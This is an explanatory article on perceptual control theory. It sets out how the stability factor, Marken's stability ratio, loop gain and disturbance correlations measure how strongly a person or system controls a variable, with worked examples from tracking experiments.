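# The stability factor, loop gain and disturbance correlations: measuring how strongly a variable is controlled

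## What is a controlled variable, and how is one tested for?

A controlled variable is a quantity that a system's own actions keep near some value, despite influences that would otherwise move it. The temperature of a shower is one when the person in it adjusts the tap to keep the water comfortable. Engineers have long built devices that control variables, such as thermostats and autopilots. In the 1950s William T. Powers, a control engineer, began to argue that people and animals work on the same principle, and that what looks like a response to a stimulus is usually an effort to keep something the organism perceives in the state it wants. Psychologists call this perceptual control theory. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, suggest that it may yet remake psychology, though it hasn't so far. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, set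 out an experimental method to go with the theory. Marken (2014), a supporter of the theory, admits in *Doing Research on Purpose* that the paper had very little effect on how psychologists run experiments.

One can use the method without accepting the theory, because the method only determines whether a given system controls a given variable, and how strongly. There are three main ways to measure this. The stability factor compares the variation expected without control with the variation that occurs. Loop gain is the size of the system's correction relative to the error that remains. The third way is to correlate the disturbance, the action and the variable with one another. All three are based on the same loop of cause and effect.

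### The control loop

In the shower, the variable is the water temperature and the reference value is the temperature the person finds comfortable. Somebody opens a hot tap in the kitchen, a disturbance that cools the shower. The person feels the cold and turns the handle towards hot, which is the action. As the water warms, the error, which is the gap between the actual and comfortable temperatures, shrinks, and the person stops turning the handle. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the error produces an action that reduces the error. If a plumber had swapped the hot and cold pipes, turning the handle towards hot would make the cold water colder, and the feedback would be positive.

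The person doesn't need to know about the kitchen tap, because feeling cold is enough. The handle has to move a lot to keep the temperature steady, so someone who recorded only the handle would see plenty of movement with no evident purpose.

In the simplest case the action and the disturbance add up. Write *o* for the output effect, the contribution of the system's actions to the variable, and *d* for the effect of the disturbance. The variable *v* is then

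*v* = *o* + *d*

This equation describes the environment. A second equation describes the system, whose action depends in some way on the variable it senses: *o* = *f*(*v*). Both hold at the same moment, so one has to solve them together. Powers did so without assuming anything about the inside of the system, except that the loop settles quickly after each disturbance. With strong negative feedback, the variable stays at about the reference value *r*, and the output effect is about *r* − *d*. If *r* is zero and a disturbance would, on its own, push the variable up by 10 units, a good controller might contribute −9.7 and leave the variable at 0.3. In a loop whose action is proportional to the error, some error has to remain, because the error drives the action.

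Powers showed that modelling a control loop as a sequence, in which the person senses, acts and then senses the result, can go wrong. If system and environment take turns, each producing its full effect before the other moves, the values settle only when the feedback is too weak to have much effect. With stronger feedback, the variable swings further at every turn. If the output instead moves only part of the way towards its new value at each turn, the stepwise model reaches the same steady state as the continuous loop. A controller that acts in steps can therefore still control well.

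### Tracking experiments

In a compensatory tracking task, a person holds a mark still on a screen while a computer pushes it around. Powers sat practised subjects in front of a cathode-ray tube, each holding a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short horizontal bar, the cursor, could move up and down over a fixed grid of dots. The computer read the angle of the stick sixty times a second, added a disturbance and drew the cursor at the sum. To make the disturbance, the computer smoothed random numbers to a bandwidth of about 0.2 Hz, or at most about one full swing every five seconds, which is slow enough for a person to keep up with. Subjects could learn about the disturbance only from the cursor, whose position already included their own movements.

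Powers began each run with the disturbance at zero and took the position where the subject held the cursor as the reference value, regardless of the instructions. He then applied the disturbance for 60 seconds, using a different pattern in each run. In earlier experiments he had used sine waves, until a critic suggested that the subjects were memorising them.

In Experiment 1 he asked subjects to hold the cursor level with the centre row of dots. The root-mean-square deviation of the cursor (the square root of the average squared deviation) was about 2% of full scale. To the same tolerance, the trace of the stick was a mirror image of the disturbance, which the subject could not see. In Experiment 2 he asked subjects to hold the cursor at "some other position" of their choice. The results were the same, around a different reference value. The apparatus and the physics had not changed, so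 the new value must have come from the subject. Engineering texts on manual control usually draw the reference value outside the person, as a feature of the task. *The Study of Living Control Systems*, by Marken, puts it inside the person, and Experiment 2 supports that placement.

Marken ran a similar task with a computer mouse and fitted two models to one participant's movements. The first treated the mouse position as a response to the cursor and, with the best-fitting delay of 600 milliseconds, accounted for 12% of the variance in mouse position. The second, a closed-loop model, accounted for 99%. However, any model that controls the cursor well must produce mouse movements that mirror the disturbance, whatever its internal structure. The result is therefore good evidence of a closed loop but weak evidence about how that loop works.

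In pursuit tracking, the target also moves, and the person tries to keep the cursor on it. The obvious candidate for the controlled variable is now the distance between cursor and target. The equation has the same form, with *d* replaced by the negative of the target's movement. But the person can now see the disturbance itself, and can anticipate it if the target follows a pattern. Compensatory tracking prevents this, which makes it the cleaner setting for measuring control.

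### The test for the controlled variable

Tracking data are easy to interpret because the experimenter has told the subject what to control. Outside such experiments, the observer usually has to work out what is being controlled, and watching isn't much help. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a rubber band with a knot in the middle. One person had been told to keep the knot over a dot on a whiteboard. The other pulled the band around, and both pens left wandering lines. The researchers asked 102 viewers what instruction the first person was following, and none answered correctly. Common guesses were that the person was copying the partner, doing the opposite, or drawing something. In an online sample, 13% answered correctly. Telling viewers to watch the knot made little difference. Five of 40 answered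 correctly, compared with four of 39 who were told to watch the pen.

The alternative is to interfere. William James made this point in 1890 with a comparison that Marken likes to repeat. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at a card placed in between, whereas Romeo finds a way round a wall that separates him from Juliet. The test for the controlled variable turns this idea into a procedure. Marken, following the psychologist Philip Runkel, lists five steps, and Powers had already insisted on a sixth.

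1. Guess which variable the system controls, preferably as a formula.
2. Apply disturbances that would move this variable if the system were not controlling it.
3. Measure how far the variable actually moves.
4. If it moves about as far as expected, drop the guess and return to step 1.
5. If none of the disturbances has its expected effect, accept the variable as controlled.
6. Confirm that the system senses the variable: block the sensing, and control should end.

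Marken's example of a guess that failed at step 4 comes from research on catching. The guess was that a fielder runs to keep the ball's apparent path straight. In 2004 Shaffer and colleagues tested this with a Frisbee, whose flight is far more irregular than a ball's, and recorded its optical path on video. The path was not straight, which ruled out the guess. Several other candidates remained, including the ball's apparent vertical speed and apparent vertical acceleration.

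Most of the difficulty is in working out what effect to expect from a disturbance. A cursor frozen by a software fault also stays put when someone disturbs it, but the subject is not controlling it. The expected effect therefore has to come from an analysis of the physical situation, and the tester has to see that the system's actions are cancelling that effect. The disturbance also has to be one that the system could oppose. A strong enough shove will move a variable that the system controls well under ordinary conditions, and the test will then reject a correct guess.

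For the sixth step, Powers put four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. The stick moved all four by equal amounts, cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and 2 and 4 in the other, and the subject picked one to hold steady. When Powers covered that cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer control it. Covering any of the others had no effect. This check matters because variables are often linked, and a system that holds one steady will steady the other by accident.

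### Why a number

Step 5 requires a yes or no answer, but the data rarely make the answer clear. No person cancels a disturbance completely, so someone has to decide how small an effect is small enough. The 2% in Experiment 1 means little without knowing how far the disturbance alone would have moved the cursor. It is impressive if the cursor would have moved across half the screen, but not if it would have moved by 3%. Powers' stability factor makes this comparison.

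A yes-or-no answer is also not enough when there are several candidate variables, as there nearly always are. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the four-cursor display that a subject could hold constant, such as the height of one cursor, the difference in height between an odd cursor and an even one, or three cursors in a straight line. With one stick, the subject can control only one of them at a time. Some candidates are much more alike than these. In the online demonstration *Control of Size*, a person keeps a rectangle the same "size" as a circle by adjusting its width, and may be controlling either its area or its perimeter. Suppose the rectangle starts at 10 by 10 and the disturbance raises its height to 12. Somebody who controls area narrows it to about 8.3, and somebody who controls perimeter narrows it to 8. Controlling area therefore also holds the perimeter to about 40.7, compared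 with 40 at the start and 44 with no correction. Both variables resist the disturbance, and blocking the person's view with cardboard would not separate them, since it would hide both at once. Choosing the better guess requires measuring how well each variable is held constant.

Fitting a model to the data can also show that the assumed reference value is wrong. Willett and colleagues built a model of the person in their video and at first used the dot as its reference position. The position of the model's pen then differed from that of the real pen by 7% of the range of movement. When they let the reference position vary, the best fit placed it to one side of the dot and reduced the error to 3%. The person had been looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to be over the dot when it was actually beside it.

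Instructions can also mislead about which variable a person is controlling. In another online demonstration, *Just Following Instructions*, a person seems to control the size of a disk while the disk's surroundings stay the same. Varying the surroundings shows that the person was controlling the relationship between the disk and them.

The task and the controlled variable can also differ when the controller is a program that has learned by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure gives such a program, the agent, a numerical reward for certain outcomes and adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of a cursor and a target, and chooses from a short list of discrete actions, such as up, down or stay. Many policies are stochastic,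 meaning that they assign each action a probability, perhaps 70% for up, 20% for stay and 10% for down, and choose at random according to those probabilities. The steps from a starting state to an end or a reset make up an episode, the counterpart of one of Powers' 60-second runs. The reward used in training does not determine what the agent keeps constant afterwards. Suppose the designers reward keeping the cursor on a target that always sits in the middle of the screen during training. An agent that holds the cursor in the middle earns as much reward as one that follows the target, and the designers can tell the two apart only by moving the target, which is the test for the controlled variable. The test is harder with a stochastic policy because the agent's action can change from one step to the next while the observation stays the same, so some of the movement in the variable comes from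 the controller and not from any disturbance.

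## How is the stability factor calculated, and what do its values mean?

In the 1978 paper on his tracking experiments, Powers calculated the stability factor, *S*, from two variances. Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, a 1989 collection that reprints the paper, gives the formula as

*S* = 1 − √(*Vexp* / *Vobs*)

*Vobs* is the observed variance, the average squared distance of the variable from its own mean during the run. *Vexp* is the expected variance, the variance the variable would have if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If the two are equal, *S* is 0 and there is no sign of control. If the variable varies less than expected, *S* is negative, and a more negative value means stronger control. A positive *S* means the actions add to the effect of the disturbance.

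### Working out the expected variance

Powers took the expected variance from the run itself, by adding the variance of the output effect to the variance of the disturbance:

*Vexp* = *Vo* + *Vd*

The same rule gives the variance of the total of two dice, which is the sum of their separate variances because neither die affects the other. In a tracking run, the hand does depend on the disturbance, if only through the cursor. The sum still reflects how much the hand and the disturbance each varied, and leaves out only the relation between them.

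Both variances have to be in the units of the variable. In one experiment, Powers had the computer distort the link between stick and cursor, so that a given stick movement had up to three times as much effect on the cursor near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most subjects didn't notice and kept the cursor as steady as before. To calculate *S* for such a run, one has to convert each stick position into its effect on the cursor and take the variance of that, because the variance of the stick's angle would give the wrong baseline.

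The sum also depends on which variable the experimenter has guessed. If the guess is the difference in height between two cursors that the stick moves in opposite directions, moving the stick changes the difference by twice as much as it moves either cursor. The sum then includes four times the stick's variance plus the variances of both cursors' disturbances.

A run of only four readings is far too short for a real test, but it shows the arithmetic.

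| Reading | Disturbance *d* | Output effect *o* | Variable *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Each column averages zero, so the variance is the mean of the squares: 30 for the disturbance, 23.5 for the output effect and 0.5 for the variable. The expected variance is the sum of the first two, 53.5, which is 107 times the observed variance. The square root of 107 is about 10.3, so *S* is about 1 − 10.3 = −9.3.

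Now suppose the person had made the same four movements in a different order: −4, −5, 2, 7. The expected variance is still 53.5, because the disturbance and the set of movements are the same. But the variable now takes the values 2, −7, −6 and 11, which have a variance of 52.5. *S* is therefore −0.01, which means the person did not control the variable, despite moving just as much as before.

### A measure of cancellation

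The reason lies in what happens when one squares a sum. The square of *o* + *d* is *o*² + *d*² + 2*od*. Averaging over the run, with each quantity measured from its mean, gives

*Vobs* = *Vo* + *Vd* + 2 cov(*o*, *d*)

where cov(*o*, *d*) is the covariance, the average product of the two. It is negative when the output effect tends to be up while the disturbance is down. The first two terms are the expected variance, so the whole difference between expected and observed variance comes from the covariance. In the first version of the example the covariance is −26.5, and 53.5 minus 53 leaves the observed 0.5.

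*S* therefore measures how completely the actions and the disturbance cancel, but not how the system achieves this. Someone who had memorised the disturbance and moved the stick with closed eyes would score as well as someone watching the cursor. Powers needed the strip of cardboard to rule out memorisation.

When the system controls well, the output effect is close to a mirror image of the disturbance, so the two have nearly the same variance. If the variances are exactly equal, the covariance is that variance times *r*, the correlation between *o* and *d*, and the formula shrinks to

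*Vexp* / *Vobs* = 1 / (1 + *r*)

A correlation of −0.96 gives a ratio of 25 and an *S* of −4, while a correlation of −0.99 gives a ratio of 100 and an *S* of −9, so a small change in a correlation near −1 changes *S* a lot. *S* also depends on the size of the movements, which a correlation ignores. If the hand always moves exactly opposite to the disturbance but 10% too far, the correlation is exactly −1, but *S* is about −14 because the variable still moves by a tenth of the disturbance, in the opposite direction.

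### The values Powers reported

Powers gave −4 to −9 as the typical range of *S* for the cursor that the subject controls in ordinary tracking. Subtracting *S* from 1 gives the ratio of the variable's expected standard deviation (the square root of its variance) to the observed one. An *S* of −4 therefore means that the observed standard deviation is a fifth of the expected one, and −9 means that it is a tenth. If the 2% deviation in Experiment 1 is typical of the same runs, the cursor would have strayed by roughly 10% to 20% of full scale had the hand moved as much but without regard to the disturbance.

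These values don't quite match the correlations in the same paper. Powers reported that the correlation between handle and disturbance, ignoring its sign, was normally higher than .99, and that he could often reach .998 in the simpler experiments. With equal variances, those correlations correspond to *S* beyond −9 and about −21. If the hand moved 10% too far, a correlation of −0.99 would give an *S* of about −7, which is closer to the reported range. But then the cursor would also correlate with the disturbance at about −0.5, and Powers found that this correlation was normally below .1 in size. More likely, "typically" and "normally" cover different mixtures of subjects and tasks. The reported range is best taken as a rough guide to what practised people achieve, and the best runs were probably well beyond it.

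The comparison does at least support the square root in the formula. Without it, values of −4 to −9 would correspond to correlations of only −0.8 to −0.9, much further from what Powers measured.

Powers reported *S* values from +1 to −1 on short runs for cursors that the subject was not controlling, and values close to 0 on ten-minute runs. *S* should be 0 for such cursors, but in a short run the hand and an unrelated disturbance can happen to move together or in opposition. These coincidences mostly average out in a longer run. Powers found correlations of up to .8 between the handle and the disturbance of an uncontrolled cursor, and a chance correlation of −0.75 is enough to produce an *S* of −1. He also treated *S* as a number of standard deviations and used it to calculate odds of thousands or billions to one against chance, but a ratio of variances doesn't give those odds by itself.

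The formula cannot produce the +1 at the upper end of Powers's range. However closely the hand follows the disturbance, the variance of their sum is at most twice the sum of their variances. The ratio of expected to observed variance is therefore never below one half, and *S* never rises above about 0.29. Either Powers used +1 loosely or he measured the observed variance from somewhere other than the mean. If he measured it from the cursor's position at the start of the run, drift away from that position would inflate the variance and raise *S*.

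This ceiling also makes the size of a positive *S* a poor measure of how badly control is failing, although a positive value can show that something is wrong. Suppose the feedback is positive and the person's actions add an effect exactly equal to the disturbance, so the variable moves twice as far as it would have alone. *S* is then at its maximum of 0.29. If the actions add nine times the disturbance, the variable moves ten times as far, yet *S* falls to 0.09. Most of the movement now comes from the person's actions, and the expected variance includes their effect, so the observed variance is not much larger than expected.

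### Marken's stability ratio

Marken uses a different baseline in his online demonstrations. In Marken (2014), *Nature of Control*, a visitor keeps a cursor under a target line with the mouse, and after each run the program displays a number labelled "Stability". This is the expected variation of the distance between cursor and target divided by the observed variation, and the expected variation is how much that distance would have varied if the visitor had done nothing. With the mouse at rest, only the disturbance is left, so the ratio is

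stability ratio = *Vd* / *Vobs*

A ratio of 1 means no control, and larger values mean stronger control. On the page, Marken writes "variation", but he uses variances for the same comparison in a published experiment. If the program divides standard deviations instead, one has to square its output before converting it.

The two scales run in opposite directions, and a careless reader can easily mix them up. A stability ratio of 4 and an *S* of −4 are both evidence of control, but the second is much the stronger. Under good control the output effect varies about as much as the disturbance, so Powers' expected variance is about twice Marken's. A stability ratio of 50 becomes a ratio of about 100 in Powers' terms, and *S* is about −9. An *S* of −4 corresponds to a stability ratio of about 12.5. In general,

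*S* ≈ 1 − √(2 × stability ratio)

Doubling the stability ratio is an approximation that gets worse as control weakens. When the variable moves little, the output effect must nearly match the disturbance in size, which limits the possible error. For a stability ratio of 50, Powers' ratio of expected to observed variance lies between about 87 and 115, so *S* is between −8.3 and −9.7. For a stability ratio of 4, Powers' ratio lies between 5 and 13, so *S* is between −1.2 and −2.6. If the variance of the output effect is known, multiplying the stability ratio by 1 + *Vo*/*Vd* gives Powers' ratio exactly.

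*Audio Control* (Marken, 2016) replaces the cursor with a tone whose pitch the listener has to hold steady with closed eyes. Marken advises beginners to practise until the stability ratio reaches at least 4. If hand and disturbance vary equally, a ratio of 4 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.88 between them, well short of the .99 that he describes as usual for people who can do the task. A listener who has only just reached that ratio therefore has only loose control of the pitch.

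The choice of baseline also changes what counts as no control. If a person leaves the mouse alone, *S* is 0 and the stability ratio is 1, and both values mean no control. If the person moves the mouse at random, as vigorously as the disturbance moves the cursor, *S* is still about 0 but the stability ratio is 0.5. By Marken's standard this is worse than doing nothing, which is correct because the cursor varies more than it would have if the mouse had been left alone.

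The two measures also differ when the hand overcorrects. Suppose the hand always opposes the disturbance but pushes twice as far as it should. The variable then moves exactly as much as it would have with no hand, only in the opposite direction, so the stability ratio is 1. Powers' expected variance, though, is five times the observed variance, and *S* is −1.2. In one sense *S* is right, because the actions do depend on the disturbance and oppose it. But the cursor is no steadier than it would have been without them. Marken's baseline is therefore better for judging whether the actions steadied the cursor, while Powers' is better for finding out whether the actions and the disturbance are connected at all.

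Neither number means much unless whoever reports it also states the baseline. A person with a mouse can do nothing by letting go of it, but "doing nothing" is less clear for a program that has to choose an action at every step.

### Control without a known reference value

Root-mean-square error is simpler than either measure, and *Nature of Control* reports it next to the stability ratio. The error must be measured from a target, and the obvious one is the target line on the screen. To show the weakness of this choice, Marken suggests keeping the cursor steady about an inch (roughly 100 pixels) to the right of the line. The error is then large, as if the person were controlling badly, but the stability ratio is also large, which indicates good control.

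The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the average offset from the target. If the cursor wobbles with a standard deviation of 4 pixels around a point 100 pixels from the target, the root-mean-square error is just over 100 pixels, almost all of it due to the offset. The stability factor compares only variances, which are measured from each variable's own mean, so constant offsets in the cursor, the disturbance or the output effect don't change it.

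This matters most where the experimenter cannot observe the reference value, as in Powers' second experiment, where subjects chose their own position for the cursor. In the pitch task, the only target is the listener's memory of the tone, so *Audio Control* reports the average frequency as well as the stability ratio. The tone starts at 440 Hz. Somebody who holds it steady at 450 Hz controls pitch well but has a slightly sharp reference. The stability ratio shows the good control and the average frequency shows the sharp reference, whereas root-mean-square error from 440 Hz would combine the two.

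Using the variance corrects only for a constant offset. If the listener's memory of the tone drifts during the run and the listener follows it, the pitch drifts too and the observed variance rises. Marken's stability ratio was nearly twice as high when he held a cursor steady as when he held a pitch steady, and he offers such drift as one explanation. (He adds that a drifting reference would increase the auditory score, which must be a slip, because a larger observed variance makes the ratio smaller.) He suggests two others, and the ratio can't show which of the three is right: sight may be more precise than hearing, or he may have had more information in the visual version because he could also hear the tone.

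### Stability in bits

Ratios are hard to compare across people or tasks because they bunch together at one end of the scale and spread out at the other. Going from 2 to 4 is the same proportional improvement as going from 50 to 100, although the second looks far bigger. Taking the logarithm makes these two steps equal.

Marken measured stability in an experiment in which two participants kept a cursor level with a moving target while he varied the horizontal gap between cursor and target from 0 to 980 pixels. He divided the variance of the vertical distance between cursor and target by the variance of the target and took the negative logarithm, which is the logarithm of the stability ratio, so higher scores meant better control. Both participants did worse as the gap widened. A simulated controller that kept the vertical distance near zero hardly got worse, while one that controlled the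 angle between cursor and target got worse much as the participants did. The squared correlation between simulated and human scores, averaged over the two participants, was .51 for distance and .99 for angle. This favours angle as the controlled variable, but the evidence comes from only two people and five gaps, and distances may be harder to judge between widely separated marks.

With Powers' expected variance and a logarithm to base 2, the measure becomes

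½ log₂(*Vexp* / *Vobs*)

which equals log₂(1 − *S*). An *S* of −4 gives 2.3, and an *S* of −9 gives 3.3. Each additional unit means that the standard deviation has halved.

If the variable has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, these units are bits in the information-theory sense. The entropy, or uncertainty, of a Gaussian variable is half the base-2 logarithm of its variance, plus a constant that does not depend on the variance. Subtracting the observed entropy from the expected entropy cancels the constant and gives the formula above. An *S* of −9 therefore means that control has removed 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the cursor's position, compared with what would remain if hand and disturbance were unrelated. For other distributions, the number is still a convenient logarithmic score, but whether it measures bits depends on their shape.

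The following conversions assume that the output effect and the disturbance have equal variances.

| Correlation of *o* and *d* | *Vexp* / *Vobs* | *S* | Stability ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.75 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.96 | 25 | −4 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| −0.99 | 100 | −9 | 50 | 3.3 |
| −0.998 | 500 | −21.4 | 250 | 4.5 |

Applying the same formula to Marken's ratio gives a figure 0.5 bits lower throughout the table, because his expected variance is half as large. Under good control, if *o* and *d* are jointly Gaussian, this lower figure is almost exactly their mutual information, which is how much one could learn about the disturbance by watching only the hand. At a correlation of −0.99 that is 2.8 bits, even though the person never sees the disturbance.

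Both figures are for a single moment. Powers' computer took sixty readings a second of a slow disturbance, so each reading was nearly the same as the one before. Multiplying 3.3 bits by sixty would greatly overestimate how fast the person was taking in information.

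## How is loop gain estimated, and why does it disagree with the stability factor?

The stability factor describes the result of a run, whatever kind of system produced it, while loop gain, *G*, describes how strongly the system opposes an error of a given size. An engineer can calculate a thermostat's loop gain from its parts, but we have to estimate a person's from behaviour. These estimates seem to disagree with the stability factors from the same experiments. Powers reported a loop gain of at least 30 for practised subjects and an *S* of −4 to −9. In the simplest model of a control loop, a gain of 30 gives an *S* of about −42.

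### How gain determines the remaining error

Take a system with a reference value of zero whose output effect is always *G* times the variable, in the opposite direction:

*o* = −*Gv*

The environment adds the disturbance, so *v* = *o* + *d*. Putting one equation into the other gives *v* = −*Gv* + *d*, and therefore

*v* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

*o* = −*Gd* / (1 + *G*)

With a gain of 9, the system cancels nine tenths of the disturbance. With a gain of 1 it cancels only half, which most people don't expect. In an exercise from *DEMO2* (Powers, 1990), the manual for a teaching program, the program disconnects a simulated controller from the cursor, and the user adjusts the controller's output constant until the output looks right for cancelling the disturbance. If the disturbance is 25 units, the output should be −25, so the right constant seems to be 1. The user then reconnects the loop and finds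 that half of the disturbance is still there, because the error that drives the output shrinks as the output moves the cursor back. A constant of 50 looks absurd while the loop is open, because an error of 30 units drives the output towards 1,500 units, but it controls well once the loop is closed.

The derivation in the 1978 paper is more general, because it doesn't assume that the system's action is proportional to the error. Powers measured every quantity from its value when no disturbance is acting. He wrote *U* for the change in action per unit change in the variable, and *V* for the change in the variable per unit change in action. Suppose a person tilts the stick 10 degrees for each centimetre that the cursor strays, and each degree moves the cursor 3 centimetres back. The units cancel in the product *UV*, which is −30, so *G* in the notation used here is 30. *U* and *V* may differ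 for small and large disturbances, so the gain may differ too. The derivation assumes only that the loop settles so quickly compared with the disturbance that its lag can be ignored. Most of the conflict between 30 and −9 comes from this assumption.

### Zero, positive and negative gain

Powers sorted systems into three classes by the sign of *UV*. *UV* is zero if the system doesn't respond to the variable, or if its actions have no effect on what it senses. In psychology's classical picture of behaviour, a stimulus produces a response and there is no feedback. Powers doubted that any organism meets this condition in ordinary life, since almost anything an animal does changes what it senses.

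If *UV* is positive, the actions add to the disturbance. At 0.5 the variable moves twice as far as the disturbance alone would move it, and at 0.9 it moves ten times as far. At 1 or above there is no steady state, and the variable runs away or oscillates. Some biologists and psychologists had suggested that organisms use positive feedback to amplify their responses. Powers thought this unlikely because useful amplification requires *UV* to be close to 1. Muscles tire and loads change, so a system tuned to 0.9 would always be close to instability.

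If *UV* is negative, the system opposes the disturbance. The product can then be any size as long as the loop remains stable, though a larger gain requires a slower response.

One person can pass between these classes within a run. In a harsher version of his distorted-stick experiment, Powers reversed the stick's effect near the centre of the screen, making the feedback there positive. Subjects jumped across that region to the nearest place where the feedback was negative again, and then tracked as usual. Powers described another experiment in a 1995 message printed with a reprint of Bourbon and Powers (1993), *Models and their worlds*. He and Marken reversed the handle's effect during a run without any visible sign. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and a simulated controller both ran away from the target at much the same rate. The person then regained control, but the simulation did not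 until Powers and Marken added a second level that could reverse the direction of its response. A fitted gain therefore describes how someone controls under particular conditions, and the person can change it when the conditions change.

### Dividing the correction by the error

The definition suggests a direct way to measure gain: apply a steady disturbance, wait for the system to settle, and divide the correction by the error. Physiology textbooks do this for the baroreceptor reflex, which steadies blood pressure. Suppose that an injection of blood into a person whose reflex is not working raises the pressure from 100 to 175 mm Hg. With the reflex working, the same injection raises it only to 125. The reflex has removed 50 of the 75 mm Hg and left 25, so the gain is 2. (Textbooks usually write −2.)

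This method requires knowing what the disturbance would have done without any correction. Finding this out for the reflex means disabling it. In a tracking task, the computer adds the disturbance, so the experimenter knows its effect exactly.

A large gain is much harder to measure than a small one. If a disturbance of 10 units leaves an error of 0.3, the gain is 9.7 divided by 0.3, or about 32. If the error is uncertain by 0.1, the gain could be anywhere from 24 to 49. People's hands are rarely steady enough to avoid such uncertainty, and the experimenter must also know the reference value just as accurately.

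Some controllers also leave no steady error. If a person keeps moving the stick for as long as the cursor is off its mark, the cursor eventually gets there, and the calculated gain is infinite. Before then, the calculated gain depends on how long the experimenter waits. Tracking experiments therefore usually use a changing disturbance and a model of the person's response over time.

### Fitting a simulated controller

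The *DEMO2* program stores 1,800 handle positions from a one-minute run. It then applies the same disturbance to a simulated controller and reports the root-mean-square difference between the real and simulated handle positions. The user adjusts the simulation to make this difference as small as possible.

The simulation has an output constant, which is its steady loop gain, and a slowing factor. A larger slowing factor makes the output move in smaller steps. The best-fitting slowing factors are so large that the output never gets near its final value before the disturbance changes again, so only the ratio of the two constants matters. Powers found that an output constant of 200 with a slowing factor of 1,500 fits as well as 1,000 with 7,500. The movements are practically the same, although the steady gain is five times larger in the second case.

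This probably explains why the 1978 paper gives the gain as "at least" 30 and adds that it may be much larger. The data rule out a small steady gain, which would leave visible errors during slow disturbances, but they don't set an upper limit.

If only the ratio matters, a single rate can replace both constants. The controller then integrates the error, so the hand moves at a speed proportional to the distance between cursor and target. Bourbon and Powers fitted this model to one person tracking a target that moved up and down at a constant speed, taking 2.8 seconds each way. The best-fitting rate was 8.64 per second, meaning that the hand moves at 8.64 units per second when the cursor is one unit from where the person wants it.

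Bourbon and Powers then kept the same rate and changed the task. In the second phase, the target changed speed unpredictably. In the third, a hidden random disturbance also moved the cursor. For each new task, they ran the simulation a few minutes before the person attempted it without practice. The correlation between simulated and actual handle positions was .981 in the second phase and .996 in the third. A regression of handle on target, fitted to the same first run, did well in the second phase, but its correlation was only .296 in the third because it did not include the cursor.

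These are predictions, so they are stronger evidence than a fit to existing data. But as with Marken's model of mouse movements, they support the closed loop much more strongly than the model's details, because a rate of 7 or 11 would also have produced high correlations. The published test also involves only one person.

Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, had 20 adults track a randomly moving target with a joystick for 45 one-minute runs, 30 in one session and 15 at least a week later. The researchers first gave each person progressively faster targets, and used the hardest level at which the person's root-mean-square error stayed below 3% of the target's range in three runs. They fitted four parameters to each run: an output gain, a delay, a damping constant and a reference value for the distance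 between cursor and target.

The parameter estimates differed between people and were fairly stable within each person, and the output gain was the most stable. Its Cronbach's alpha was .976. Alpha measures consistency and reaches 1 when people differ by the same amounts in every run, but it also rises with the number of runs. If Parker and colleagues calculated it over all 45 runs, as their description suggests, the estimate from a single run would have a reliability of only about .48. People's parameters also shifted somewhat between blocks, by different amounts for different people.

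Each person's model, fitted to the first 15 runs, reproduced that person's later cursor movements with an error of 2.05% of the target's range on the same day and 1.82% a week later. Models fitted to the other participants did almost as well, with errors of 2.11% and 1.91%. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = .027) but tiny. The participants kept the cursor within about 3% of the target, so a model that always put the cursor exactly on the target would have had an error of at most about 3%. The fitted models were only modestly better.

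Parker and colleagues call their output gain the total loop gain. But in their equations it is a rate, like Bourbon and Powers' 8.64, because it sets how fast the output changes in response to an error. The damping constant makes the output decay, and under a steady disturbance the output settles where this decay balances the response to the error. The steady loop gain is therefore the output gain divided by the damping constant. Two participants with the same output gain could have quite different steady gains if their damping constants differ.

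Two earlier studies by Bourbon and his colleagues tested predictions over longer periods. According to Parker and colleagues, one followed five people for a year and the other followed Bourbon for five years. The correlation between simulated and actual movements was about .98 in both. Neither study measured whether the fitted parameters had changed.

### Gain at each frequency

An integrating controller has no single gain. During a slow swing of the disturbance, the hand has time to build up a large correction from a small error. During a fast swing it doesn't, and the error has to be larger. For a controller with rate *k*, the gain at frequency *f* is

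*G*(*f*) = *k* / (2π*f*)

With *k* = 8.64, the gain is 69 for a disturbance that takes 50 seconds per cycle (0.02 Hz) and 6.9 for one that takes five seconds (0.2 Hz). The gain falls to 1 at about 1.4 Hz, which engineers call the crossover frequency.

In the 1950s and 1960s, Duane McRuer and other engineers who studied pilots measured gain separately at each frequency. The usual method is to build the disturbance from several sine waves, then measure how strongly the cursor and the person's output respond to each wave and with what delay. Dividing the output's response by the cursor's gives the gain at that wave's frequency.

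Loop gain can be estimated by comparing both the hand and the cursor with the known sine waves in the disturbance. The person's tremor does not bias this estimate because it is unrelated to those sine waves. Dividing the movement of the hand by the movement of the cursor, without using the disturbance, gives a biased estimate. At frequencies where there is no disturbance, the cursor moves only because the hand does, so the ratio is 1, which has the wrong sign for a controller, whatever the person's real gain. At other frequencies, tremor biases the ratio less.

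McRuer found that the results fit a simple model, which became known as the crossover model. Near the crossover frequency, the person and machine together behave like an integrator with a delay, because people adapt to the machine. If the stick sets the cursor's position, they integrate the error. If it sets the cursor's speed, the machine already integrates, so they respond roughly in proportion to the error. The loop gain is therefore a property of the person and machine together, and it can stay much the same while the person's contribution changes substantially.

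The delay limits the gain. If a person takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the correction for a fast disturbance arrives after the disturbance has changed. With that delay and a crossover frequency of 0.8 Hz, which is not unusual for a person, a disturbance at 0.8 Hz moves the cursor nearly 1.8 times as far as it would with the hand at rest. Raising the gain suppresses slow disturbances better but also raises the crossover frequency, and the loop becomes unstable once the delay reaches a quarter of a cycle at that frequency.

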